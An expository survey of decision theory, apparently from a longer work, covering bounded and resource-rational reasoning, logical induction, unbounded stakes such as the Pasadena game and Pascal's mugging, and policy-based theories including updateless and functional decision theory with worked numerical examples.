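The walker might accept doing badly after a few strange signals if she does well on average. With a credence of 0.6 in rain, always taking the umbrella gives her 5, and knowing the weather would give her 7. So she can get 5/7 of the best average without reading the signal, and under a stronger conjecture no polynomial-time method guarantees more for every program. But the proof needs programs with an enormous number of possible signals. If the number is modest, she can run the program many times assuming rain and as many times assuming fine weather, and count how often each assumption produces the signal she received.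 With enough runs, she can get as close as she likes to the best average, with a probability as close as she likes to 1.

Liu's theorems extend Savage's problem about the digit of pi to ordinary bets on the weather, since a mathematical fact may determine what the walker's evidence supports. As Liu stresses, the theorems concern a method that must work for every signal-generating process, but many real processes have enough structure to be easy.

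### Thinking no more than it is worth

Psychologists have used expected utility itself to explain why people fall short of it. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, treat the mind as making the best use of limited computing power. The researcher specifies the problem a mental process solves, the mechanisms the brain could run, and what each costs in time and effort. The model then predicts that people use the mechanism with the highest value of

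expected utility of the result − expected cost of the computation.

This is close to bounded optimality, but it is about people and explicitly deducts utility for thinking. It has been applied to anchoring, people's tendency to make estimates close to the number they started from. Suppose someone's starting guess is wrong by 100 and each adjustment halves the error. Each unit of error lowers her utility by 1, and each adjustment lowers it by 10. The first three adjustments reduce the loss from error by 50, 25 and 12.5, but a fourth would reduce it by only 6.25, which is less than the 10 she would lose by adjusting. She should therefore stop after three, with her estimate still off by 12.5 in the direction of her starting guess. This remaining bias looks irrational only if adjusting doesn't lower her utility.

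Edward Vul and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, applied similar reasoning to people who decide by imagining how things might turn out. Such a person draws a few possible outcomes at random from her credences and acts on the majority. Suppose she is betting on one of two events, and that over many bets the probability of the first event is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If she always knew which event was more probable, she would win 75 per cent of the time. She wins about 67 per cent of the time with one sample and 70 per cent with three. Drawing samples takes time that she could spend on further bets, so three samples give her more wins per hour than one only if carrying out a decision takes more than 39 times as long as drawing a sample.

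These bets all have equal stakes. If an act has a 99 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000, its expected utility is about −9, but ten samples will not include the loss about 90 per cent of the time. The calculation also assumes that she can draw samples from credences that already take account of her evidence. The hardness results imply that no fast method can draw such samples in general, so a few samples are enough only when drawing them is feasible and rare disasters are not at stake.

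The more freely a researcher may choose the costs, the harder it is for observations to refute such models. If people in the anchoring example adjust their guesses only once, she can say that adjusting must cost more than 25. Without limits on such revisions, almost any behaviour is the best use of some imagined resources, just as almost any choice fits expected utility if we may redescribe the outcomes. Fixing the costs in advance makes a model testable. The anchoring model, for instance, predicts that people will adjust further when errors cost more, and will adjust less when time costs more. If they didn't, that model would be wrong, though someone could still look for another resource-rational explanation.

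In *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, Rahnev (2020) asks researchers to keep resource-rational analysis, as a method, separate from the claim that people really are resource-rational. He thinks Lieder and Griffiths sometimes slide from one to the other. In *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational*, Levy (2023) similarly allows that assuming rationality within limits may be a sound method, but denies that the mind's algorithms count as approximating Bayesian rationality. Their caution seems right, since a method that assumes people use their resources well can't by itself be evidence that they do.

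### Closer is not always better

So far, "closer to the ideal" has meant getting more expected utility. It can also mean reasoning with fewer faults, and an agent with fewer faults may make worse choices. Suppose an investor can pay $40 for a share that will return $100 if a venture succeeds. Her evidence supports a credence of 0.3 in success, but she is overconfident and her credence is 0.5. She also wrongly believes that she must pay a $20 fee.

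| Errors she makes | Expected gain as she sees it | What she does | Real expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 − 40 − 20 = −$10 | declines | 0 |
| Overconfidence only | 50 − 40 = $10 | buys | 30 − 40 = −$10 |
| Neither | 30 − 40 = −$10 | declines | 0 |

Correcting her mistake about the fee costs her $10 on average, because the two errors had cancelled out. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster described this pattern in their theory of the second best (1956). If one condition for the best result can't be met, meeting more of the others may make things worse.

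The philosopher Julia Staffel takes up the question for credences in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019). She defends the value of approximating the ideal, but how a thinker approaches it matters. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain, though the two should add up to 1. We can measure the inaccuracy of her credences by squaring each one's distance from the truth, which is 1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't, and adding the squares.

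| Credences in rain and no rain | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.28 |

Raising both credences by 0.1 makes her more accurate whatever the weather, and even going halfway would help. Raising only her credence in rain, by 0.2, also makes the credences add up to 1, but leaves her less accurate if it stays dry. So there is a way to repair incoherent credences that improves accuracy whatever happens, and a limited thinker has reason to follow it even if she never becomes fully coherent. As with the investor, though, a particular decision may still go worse when another error remains, because the guarantee covers only accuracy.

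### Beliefs that no quick trader can beat

Some researchers no longer judge limited reasoners by how far they fall short of a logically omniscient one. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues' *Logical Induction* (2016) adapts the idea that a trader should not be able to exploit a rational agent's credences. The reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 for every mathematical claim each day, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. A share in a claim pays 1 if the claim is true. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

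Suppose that each day brings a claim that some digit of pi, too remote to compute in time, is 7. If the reasoner keeps pricing these claims at 0.3, a trader can sell a share in each. About one in ten turns out true, so the trader earns 0.2 a share on average, and if it limits its stakes carefully, its profits grow without bound. The reasoner must therefore bring its prices close to 0.1, unless some quick method predicts the digits better. This supports Hacking's view of uncomputed digits and replaces his vague limit on what is excused with an exact one. The reasoner may overlook a pattern for a while, but not forever if a fast algorithm could profit from it.

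Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable reasoner can meet the standard, and that its credences approach coherence in the limit. Their algorithm is far too slow to use. The standard also doesn't guarantee good credences on any given day, since a reasoner can meet it and still make any finite number of bad bets before it learns.

The standard also covers only beliefs, not choices. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer (2023) extend the approach to choices in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. Their agent faces a long series of decisions, and each time it picks an option and estimates the reward. It compares itself with hypotheses, which are fast programs that recommend an option and predict its reward. The agent must not keep overestimating its own rewards. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects, the agent must test its recommendations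 repeatedly, and may keep rejecting them only if the rewards fall short of the predictions.

Suppose that in every round one option pays $6 for certain and the other pays $10 if a new remote digit of pi is below 7. An agent that otherwise always takes the $6 must test a hypothesis that recommends the bet and predicts a reward of $6.90. In the tests the bet pays about $7 on average, so the agent has no reason to reject the hypothesis and has to learn to take the bet. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that agents of this kind come to value such bets at their expected reward, even though no random process produces the digits and the agent never computes them in time.

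The agent thus ends up weighing rewards by probabilities without obeying any axiom that requires logical omniscience. But this result, like the old long-run argument for averaging, depends on repetition. The agent can safely go on testing bad advice indefinitely because every reward lies within fixed limits and there is always another round. A patient deciding whether to have an operation makes the choice only once and could die from testing bad advice.

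## From 2004: unbounded stakes and very small probabilities

When there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, expected utility theory has problems that no amount of computing power would solve. Some gambles have no expected utility. In other choices, every option has an expected utility, but a tiny chance of an enormous gain or loss outweighs all the likely outcomes combined.

### A game without an expectation

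The St Petersburg game has an infinite expected payoff. In *Vexing expectations* (2004), the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek described a related game, the Pasadena game, whose expected payoff does not exist. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is even, where each dollar is worth one unit of utility.

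| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Payoff | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −4 |
| Probability × payoff | 1 | −1/2 | 1/3 | −1/4 |

If we add the numbers in the last row in this order, the running total approaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. If we take two gains for every loss, as in 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + …, it approaches about 1.04. With one gain for every two losses, it approaches about 0.35. The mathematician Bernhard Riemann proved that one can rearrange a series of this kind to reach any total, as Riddle explains in *Rearranging the Alternating Harmonic Series*. Since listing the outcomes in a different order doesn't change the game, the game has no definite expected utility.

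Suppose an agent can play for 90 cents, and adds up terms until further ones barely change the total. If she uses the first order, her total is about 69 cents and she declines. If she takes two gains for every loss, it is about 104 cents and she plays. Calculating for longer only makes her more confident in the answer her order gives. This problem differs from the hardness results, which concerned credences that exist but take too long to compute, because here there is no correct number to approximate.

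Real games have to end, but the expected payoff still depends on how the game is cut off. If play stops after 100 tosses, the expected payoff is about 0.69. If the casino can pay wins up to toss 199 but the player cannot pay losses beyond toss 100, it is about 1.03. The two versions differ only in outcomes whose total probability is below one in 10³⁰.

Nover and Hájek rejected the reply that the order of the tosses is the natural one. A wheel could offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities without any sequence of tosses. Nover and Hájek also rejected proposals to restrict decision theory to finitely many states or to bounded utilities.

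### Ranking Pasadena and Altadena

The Altadena game pays one dollar more than the Pasadena game however the coin lands, so anyone offered a choice between them on the same series of tosses should pick Altadena. Expected utility theory doesn't require this choice, because neither game has an expected utility. A standard set of axioms doesn't require it either. In *Complex Expectations*, Hájek and Nover report a proof by Terrence Fine that any finite values for the two games are consistent with those axioms, even values that rank Pasadena higher.

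In 2008 the philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed comparing the two options state by state before adding anything up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his formula for the relative expectation of option f over option g:

REU(f, g) = Σ P(S) · [u(f in S) − u(g in S)], summed over the states S.

Altadena pays 1 more than Pasadena in every state, so its relative expectation over Pasadena is 1. But in a choice between Pasadena and not playing, the differences are Pasadena's payoffs, and their sum again depends on the order in which they are added. The relative expectation is also undefined if each game uses its own coin.

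Kenny Easwaran took a different approach in *Strong and weak expectations* (2008), based on repeated play. The average payoff from the Pasadena game never settles permanently, because rare, enormous wins and losses keep disturbing it. But after any sufficiently large number of plays, the average will very probably be close to 0.69. Easwaran called this figure the game's weak expectation.

Paul Bartha proved in *Making Do Without Expectations* that some similar games lack even a weak expectation. In *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, Alexander (2011) used a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation may be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. The old long-run argument for averaging had the same weakness.

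Meacham, in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, sorts each game's outcomes from worst to best and then subtracts one sorted list from the other, so it makes no difference which coin produced which outcome. To compare Pasadena with not playing, he adds a later rule of Easwaran's, which leaves out payoffs above a certain size and then gradually raises the limit. (Easwaran himself was agnostic about that rule, because he lacked a principled argument for it.)

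| Choice | Relative expectation | Weak expectation | Meacham's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altadena or Pasadena, same coin | Altadena, by 1 | Altadena, by 1 | Altadena, by 1 |
| Altadena or Pasadena, separate coins | no answer | Altadena, by 1 | Altadena, by 1 |
| Pasadena or not playing | no answer | Pasadena, by 0.69 | Pasadena, by 0.69 |
| St Petersburg with or without an extra dollar | with, by 1 | no answer | with, by 1 |

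### Pascal's mugging

Very large finite stakes cause problems even when every option has an expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, named the problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later retold it as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him with 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger will deliver, handing over the wallet brings him an expected 1,000 happy days, which is worth more than the money. If he thinks the chance is smaller, the mugger can promise more days.

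Pascal could answer that larger promises are less credible. If each tenfold increase in the promise cuts his credence by more than a factor of ten, raising the promise makes the offer worse. That is a sensible way to treat a mugger's promises, but expected utility theory does not require credences to fall that fast.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas 2023) uses a case in which the probabilities are given. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each looks good. The person makes 50,000 trades, is left with less than one chance in 10²¹ of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ happy years, and dies that night.

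Anyone who evaluates such tickets has to accept one of three things:

- Fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness: for any sure good and any probability above zero, however small, there is some finite prize such that the small chance of it is better.
- Timidity: sometimes no increase in a prize, however large, makes up for a tiny reduction in its probability.
- Intransitivity: each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

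Under expected utility theory, fanaticism follows exactly when utility has no upper limit. A chance p of a prize beats a sure good if the prize has more than 1/p times the utility, and without a limit such a prize always exists. Buchak's risk weighting doesn't prevent fanaticism. If r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance is weighted as one in a trillion, so the prize only has to be larger. Many moral theories set no upper limit, including those on which saving n lives is n times as good as saving one.

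### A ceiling on utility

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to give utility an upper limit. If no outcome is more than a million times as good for Pascal as keeping his wallet, he can ignore any promise that he thinks has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being kept. This option keeps expected utility maximisation and all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. If losses have a limit too, nobody can construct a Pasadena game in units of utility.

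But near the ceiling, vast gains count for almost nothing. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, a fair coin decides what happens.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

Suppose the ceiling on utility is 1, and 10¹⁰ happy years have a utility within 10⁻¹² of it. If the extra second of misery lowers utility by 10⁻¹¹, B loses at least ten times as much on tails as it gains on heads. The agent must then choose A to avoid an even chance of one more second of misery. Raising the ceiling moves the problem to larger numbers, but it also lets the mugger succeed at smaller probabilities.

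A ceiling on utility can also favour long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose splendid recorded history is fake, according to an unlikely conspiracy theory. Suppose a citizen gives the theory a credence of one in a thousand. If the records are true, the world is within a millionth of the ceiling, so a benefit for everyone alive adds less than a millionth. If they are false, a benefit for a few people might add two thousandths, which her credence reduces to two millionths in expectation. She should therefore prefer benefiting a few people if the records are false to benefiting everyone if they are true.

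### Ignoring small probabilities

Another response is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Nicolas Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton revived it in 2019. In its simple form, the rule's advice depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. "Ten happy years" may have a probability of one half, but every exact way those years could go has a tiny probability, and nobody can ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a more careful version, in which the agent ignores the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes except to break ties.

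Suppose the threshold is one in 100,000. The agent will give up nothing for a prize whose probability is just below that, however large the prize, but she will still give up any sure good for a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of some larger finite prize. Close to the threshold, a tiny difference in probability can outweigh any difference in the size of the prizes. If the probability of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is a trillionth of a per cent below the threshold, she must rank that chance no higher than a chance just above the threshold of creating a single life.

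Small risks also add up. Someone who ignores a one-in-a-million risk of death every day for 10,000 days runs a total risk of about 1 per cent. She could apply the threshold to her whole life instead of to each day, but then she has to decide which choices to group together.

Petra Kosonen has argued that people who ignore small probabilities are also open to money pumps, because they violate independence. Suppose a woman ignores probabilities below one in 100,000 and values every dollar equally. If a fair coin lands heads, she will choose between $1,000 for certain and a 1.5-in-100,000 chance of a billion dollars. If it lands tails, she will get nothing. After heads, she would take the chance of a billion, which has an expected value of $15,000. Before the toss, her overall chance of the billion is only 0.75 in 100,000, so she ignores it, while an even chance of $1,000 is worth $500 to her.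 She will therefore pay $100 to commit herself to the $1,000, though she could have chosen it after heads without paying. She can avoid this by letting past risks or plans count in later choices, as Machina and McClennen proposed.

A ceiling seems the better of the two remedies for someone choosing for herself, since it breaks none of the axioms and extra years plausibly add little eventually. It is harder to defend for someone who wants to do as much good as possible, because saving a life matters to the person saved no matter how many others are already safe.

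### The price of avoiding fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity has serious drawbacks, whatever its source. Suppose that a raffle ticket has a 0.1 probability of winning, and that a win saves 1,000 lives. We change the prize so that it saves 10,000 lives in 99 per cent of winning cases and 999 in the rest. This looks like a great improvement. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand such changes, the ticket saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives with probability 0.099 and otherwise none. Someone who thinks that no number of lives saved with probability 0.099 could be better than 1,000 saved with probability 0.1 has to reject at least one of these changes.

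Timidity also makes the best choice depend on remote events that the agent cannot affect. If enough good things happened in distant galaxies long ago, the world may already be near the ceiling, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would have only trivial value. In his 2022 defence of fanaticism, Hayden Wilkinson similarly argues that a donor might have to investigate how happy ancient civilisations were before choosing a charity. He adds that she might know she would favour the long shot whatever she found, yet have to reject it until she had done the research.

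### What fanatics have to accept

Fanatics have trouble satisfying dominance. Suppose someone with unbounded utility holds a St Petersburg game that pays in utility. Every possible result is finite, so whichever one she got, she would exchange it for a fresh play of the same game. The fresh play is therefore better than every possible result of the game she holds, but it can't be better than that game, because the two are identical.

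This problem does not depend on expected utility theory. Beckstead and Thomas start with any prize x₀. Fanaticism implies that a 1/2 chance of some prize x₁ is better than x₀ for certain, that a 1/4 chance of some prize x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. A gamble that offers all these chances is better than each of its outcomes.

Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs pointed out in 2021 that people with such preferences will give up utility to avoid information. If the person with the St Petersburg game looks at her result, she will trade it and one unit of utility for a fresh play. She knows before looking that this would leave her with an equally good game minus one unit, so she has reason to give up to one unit not to look. Someone who maximises expected utility is therefore exposed to a loss similar to those in money pumps, which are usually used to argue against violating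 the axioms.

Fanatics must also prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to the certainty of any finite good. Doubting fanaticism may not be enough to avoid it. According to Beckstead and Thomas, someone who handles moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility must be fanatical if she gives any credence to a fanatical theory.

In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel responded to their paradox by treating decision theory as a tool that breaks when values are huge and that people can sometimes set aside without being irrational. That is a reasonable attitude to the devil's tickets, but it is less helpful to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing an unlikely catastrophe, because they need to know how large the stakes must be before the tool breaks.

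### Requiring only stochastic dominance

The philosopher Christian Tarsney has proposed that rationality may require only that an agent avoid stochastically dominated options, which is much less than maximising expected utility. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a probability of reaching every level of value, and a higher probability of reaching some level. This requirement can seem far too weak when options are considered alone, because neither a sure gain of 1 nor an even chance of gaining 3 dominates the other. But an agent who cares about the total value of the world is also uncertain about everything she can't affect, and adding that uncertainty to both options can make one dominate the other.

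For example, suppose the rest of the world adds an amount that is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the probability that it is more than x units from zero is e^(−x/10).

| Chance of a total of at least | −10 | 0 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the sure gain of 1 | 83.4% | 54.8% | 20.3% |
| With an even chance of 3 | 84.0% | 56.5% | 21.6% |

The bet is now ahead at every level, including those not in the table, so the agent must take it. But a bet with less than about a 9.5 per cent chance of winning never dominates a sure gain of 1, however large the prize. Ordinary reasoning about expected value therefore still holds for moderate probabilities, and the agent may refuse the mugger's offer.

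She may also pay him, since neither choice dominates the other. The 9.5 per cent limit depends on how uncertain she is about the rest of the world, and it falls to about one in a million if we replace 10 with a million in the formula. The shape of the uncertainty also matters. If the background value followed a bell curve, the even chance of 3 would never dominate, however wide the curve was. An agent who cares only about an outcome with little background uncertainty gets almost no guidance, and may even turn down a 99 per cent chance of 1,000 in favour of a sure gain of 1.

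Even this weak requirement is controversial when utility is unbounded. Meacham discusses a player who may add a fair "double or nothing" toss to the St Petersburg game. The original game pays 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/8, and so on. Adding the toss leaves the probabilities of 2, 4 and all higher prizes unchanged, but replaces the 1/2 chance of getting 1 with a 1/2 chance of getting nothing. The original game therefore dominates, and she must refuse the toss. Yet if she knew how much she had won, she would think the toss fair, whatever the amount.

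Several philosophers have rejected stochastic dominance because of such cases. Meacham keeps it because only the probabilities and utilities of the outcomes seem relevant to what the player should choose. The conflict disappears if utility has an upper limit, because no casino could then keep doubling the prize's utility.

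## 2009 to 2026: judging policies instead of single acts

Causal decision theorists advise someone who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor to become a person who takes one box, but they call taking one box a mistake once the boxes are in front of her. Several newer theories avoid this mismatch by applying expected utility to policies, which are plans for what the agent does in every situation it might meet. On these theories, the rational act is the one that the best policy prescribes, even if another act would turn out better in that situation.

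### Paying the driver

The idea grew out of a dispute in moral philosophy in the 1980s. Derek Parfit described a traveller stranded in a desert, and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) assigns numbers to the case. A driver offers to take the traveller to the city if he will pay her $1,000 when they arrive. She cannot make him pay, but she can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether he will. Dying in the desert would be as bad for him as losing $1 million.

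Once he is in the city, paying gains him nothing, so CDT implies that he should keep the money. So does EDT, even though it supports taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because he already knows that he is safe and paying is no longer evidence of anything he wants. But a traveller who foresees this cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave him behind. As a policy, paying is worth 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990, while refusing is worth 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000.

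The philosopher David Gauthier held that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is also rational to act on it, so the traveller should pay. Parfit rejected the inference. He imagined a man who, when a robber threatens his family, takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but what he does under its influence is not. In 1994 Gauthier narrowed his claim. It is rational to carry out a plan, he now held, only if the agent then does better than if she had never adopted it. The traveller passes this test, because he is alive and only $1,000 poorer. (McClennen's resolute choice also lets an earlier plan count in a later decision.)

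A variant of Newcomb's problem makes the same trade less attractive. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if she expects the chooser to leave the thousand behind after seeing both boxes full. Most people think that someone who sees the million should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two cases have the same structure, since in each the agent gets a benefit worth a million only if predicted to give up a thousand later. They conclude that intuitions about such cases depend too much on the wording to be trusted. But one could also conclude that paying the driver seems right because of gratitude and promise-keeping, and that a traveller who cared about neither should keep his money.

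### A coin that has already landed

In 2009 Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, described a case that became known as counterfactual mugging, in which the agent pays and gets nothing in return. A reliable and honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and he asks for the money.

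| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the toss, she would gladly commit to paying. After tails, paying just loses her $100, and she should refuse according to both CDT and EDT. She should also refuse under Gauthier's later test, since she would have been better off without the policy. Her only reason to pay depends on a possibility she knows did not occur. Paying therefore violates separability, Hammond's requirement that a present choice must not depend on what might have happened earlier.

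Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed a theory in the same year under which she should pay. His updateless decision theory ranks policies by the credences the agent had before observing anything. If π is a policy,

EU(π) = Σ P(o if the agent follows π) · u(o), summed over the outcomes o.

The agent finds the policy with the highest value and follows it. Seeing tails determines only which part of the policy the agent carries out, and does not change the probabilities in the formula.

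An updateless agent never needs to bind itself in advance, because it already acts as it would have bound itself to act. It also has no reason to pay to avoid free information, because the information cannot make it depart from its plan. But it sets aside what it has learned when that information matters most. It is also unclear which earlier credences the agent should use. Suppose the predictor uses a remote digit of pi instead of a coin, and the agent has computed the digit. To justify paying, the agent must return to the credences it had before the computation and give weight to a possibility it now knows is contradictory.

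Another difficulty is the large number of policies. With forty possible observations and two acts available after each, there are over a trillion policies. Savage thought it ridiculous to suppose that anyone could choose a single plan for a whole life, but updateless decision theory makes such a plan the standard for every choice.

### Changing the output

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, or FDT, gives a more detailed account of how other things can depend on an agent's choice. An early version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes it as a generalisation of Dai's theory. FDT treats an agent's choice as the output of a computation that may also take place elsewhere. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both display 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though no signal passes between them. Similarly, if a predictor has worked through the agent's reasoning accurately,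 his prediction matches her choice because both result from the same computation.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It includes ordinary causal dependence but not mere correlation. If both calculators happen to be pink, the colour of one does not depend on the colour of the other.

The three theories differ only in the probabilities they use:

- EDT: Σ P(s | Act = a) · u(a, s)
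- CDT: Σ P(s | do(Act = a)) · u(a, s)
- FDT: Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) · u(a, s)

Each sum runs over the states s. G is a diagram of what depends on what, and FDT(P, G) is the output of the agent's decision procedure with her credences P and the diagram as inputs. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" operation sets a variable to a value and then updates only the variables that depend on it. A follower of CDT imagines a change in her act, whereas a follower of FDT imagines a change in the output of her procedure and in everything that depends on that output. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, describes the rule as choosing the output with the best effects across all instances of the algorithm.

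In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, the calculation runs as follows.

1. Set the output to "one box". The agent takes one box, and the million is there with probability 0.99, so the expected value is $990,000.
2. Set the output to "both boxes". The million is there with probability 0.01, so the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.
3. Choose the output with the higher value, which is "one box".

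If the predictor went only by the colour of the agent's eyes, changing the output would not change the prediction, and she should take both boxes. FDT likewise allows Susan to smoke, because the lesion is not based on a prediction of her decision. Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction by pointing out that, before the prediction is made, a follower of CDT would gladly bind herself to take one box, but she would see no benefit in binding herself not to smoke.

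*Cheating Death in Damascus* sets the value of survival at 1,000 and the fare to Aleppo at 1 in the Death in Damascus problem, and assumes that Death predicts perfectly. If the man's decision procedure outputs "stay", Death is in Damascus and he gets 0. If it outputs "go", Death is in Aleppo and he gets −1, so he should stay. If he can pay 1 for a coin toss that Death cannot predict, buying it has an expected value of ½ × 1,000 − 1 = 499, so he should buy it.

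A further version lets the man climb Mount Olympus, where those who die get to speak with the gods. Allowing for the climb, Olympus is worth 500 if Death is there and −1 if he is not. Wherever Death is, the man would do better in either city than on Olympus, so CDT rules out the climb. But Death will be wherever the man goes, so the man would get 500 on Olympus and 0 in either city. FDT and EDT therefore both recommend climbing.

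EDT and FDT recommend different actions in XOR blackmail, a case that Soares and Benja Fallenstein published in 2015. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter if either the house has no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving it, or the house has termites and she will refuse to pay. She has just received the letter, which explains all this.

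| Policy | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | no letter, −$1,000,000 | letter, −$1,000 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | letter, −$1,000,000 | no letter, 0 |

By EDT she should pay. Given the letter, paying means that the house is certainly sound, and refusing means that it certainly has termites. The tickle defence does not help, since this remains true however well she knows her own motives. By CDT she should refuse, because paying does not remove termites. By FDT, changing her output changes when the letter arrives but not the chance of termites. If that chance is 0.1, paying is worth −$100,900 and refusing −$100,000, so she should refuse. (*Cheating Death in Damascus* subtracts the $1,000 even when termites prevent the letter from arriving, which widens the gap but leaves the ranking the same.)

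People who are disposed to pay have termites as often as anyone else, and they lose $1,000 whenever their house is sound, though an evidential theorist can reply that everyone who pays turns out to have a sound house. This is a stronger case against EDT than Newcomb's problem, where EDT's followers end up richer. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with Lewis that EDT amounts to managing the news, but deny that Newcomb's problem shows this, because FDT and other rivals of EDT also recommend taking one box there.

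### Supposing something mathematically impossible

To evaluate taking both boxes, a follower of FDT must suppose that her decision procedure outputs "both boxes". If it actually outputs "one box", it does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. She therefore has to reason about what would be true if a mathematical falsehood were true. Philosophers call claims about such impossible cases counterpossibles, and they have no settled account of how to assess them.

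Conditioning on the output fails when an agent is sure of taking one box, because she gives the alternative, A, a probability of 0, which leaves P(S & A)/P(A) undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider letting the agent ask what would happen if she used a different procedure. She would then have to imagine that everyone who predicts her real procedure predicts as if it were the other one, which is again impossible.

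Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, explains why the gap matters. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something false and accept whatever follows from it. An agent who reasoned this way from the false supposition that FDT recommends both boxes could conclude that the opaque box would be empty and also that it would contain a million, because everything follows from a contradiction. If she instead blocks some of these inferences, she may be certain of the axioms of arithmetic without being certain of what they imply, in which case her credences are no longer probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's representation theorem covers FDT, but Schwarz doubts this because the theorem assumes that an agent's credences remain coherent when she makes a supposition.

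Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, whereas an agent who has finished deliberating knows her output. In practice, Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent the diagram G as an input. Pearl showed how to infer causal diagrams from observations and experiments, but they acknowledge that no one has done the same for logical dependence.

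FDT's recommendation often depends on how the diagram is drawn. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares assume that whether someone is a psychopath depends on how their decision procedure would respond to various situations. Pressing Egan's button would then make Paul a psychopath, so he should refrain. They note that psychopathy could instead be drawn as something that bypasses his reasoning and partly controls his actions. They treat the brain lesion in the assassin's case this second way. Since 20 per cent of people have the lesion, and shooting is worth −30 with it and 10 without it, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 whenever the decision is up to the assassin, so he should shoot. If Paul's psychopathy were treated the same way, FDT would tell him to press the button whenever his credence that he is a psychopath was below 1/11.

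In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about which computation a physical process runs. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly where ours shows none. The two machines compute different functions if the sign means the same on both, but they compute the same function in different notation if the foreign sign means the opposite of ours. The answer depends on how people interpret the display, and it seems odd that a rational choice should depend on that.

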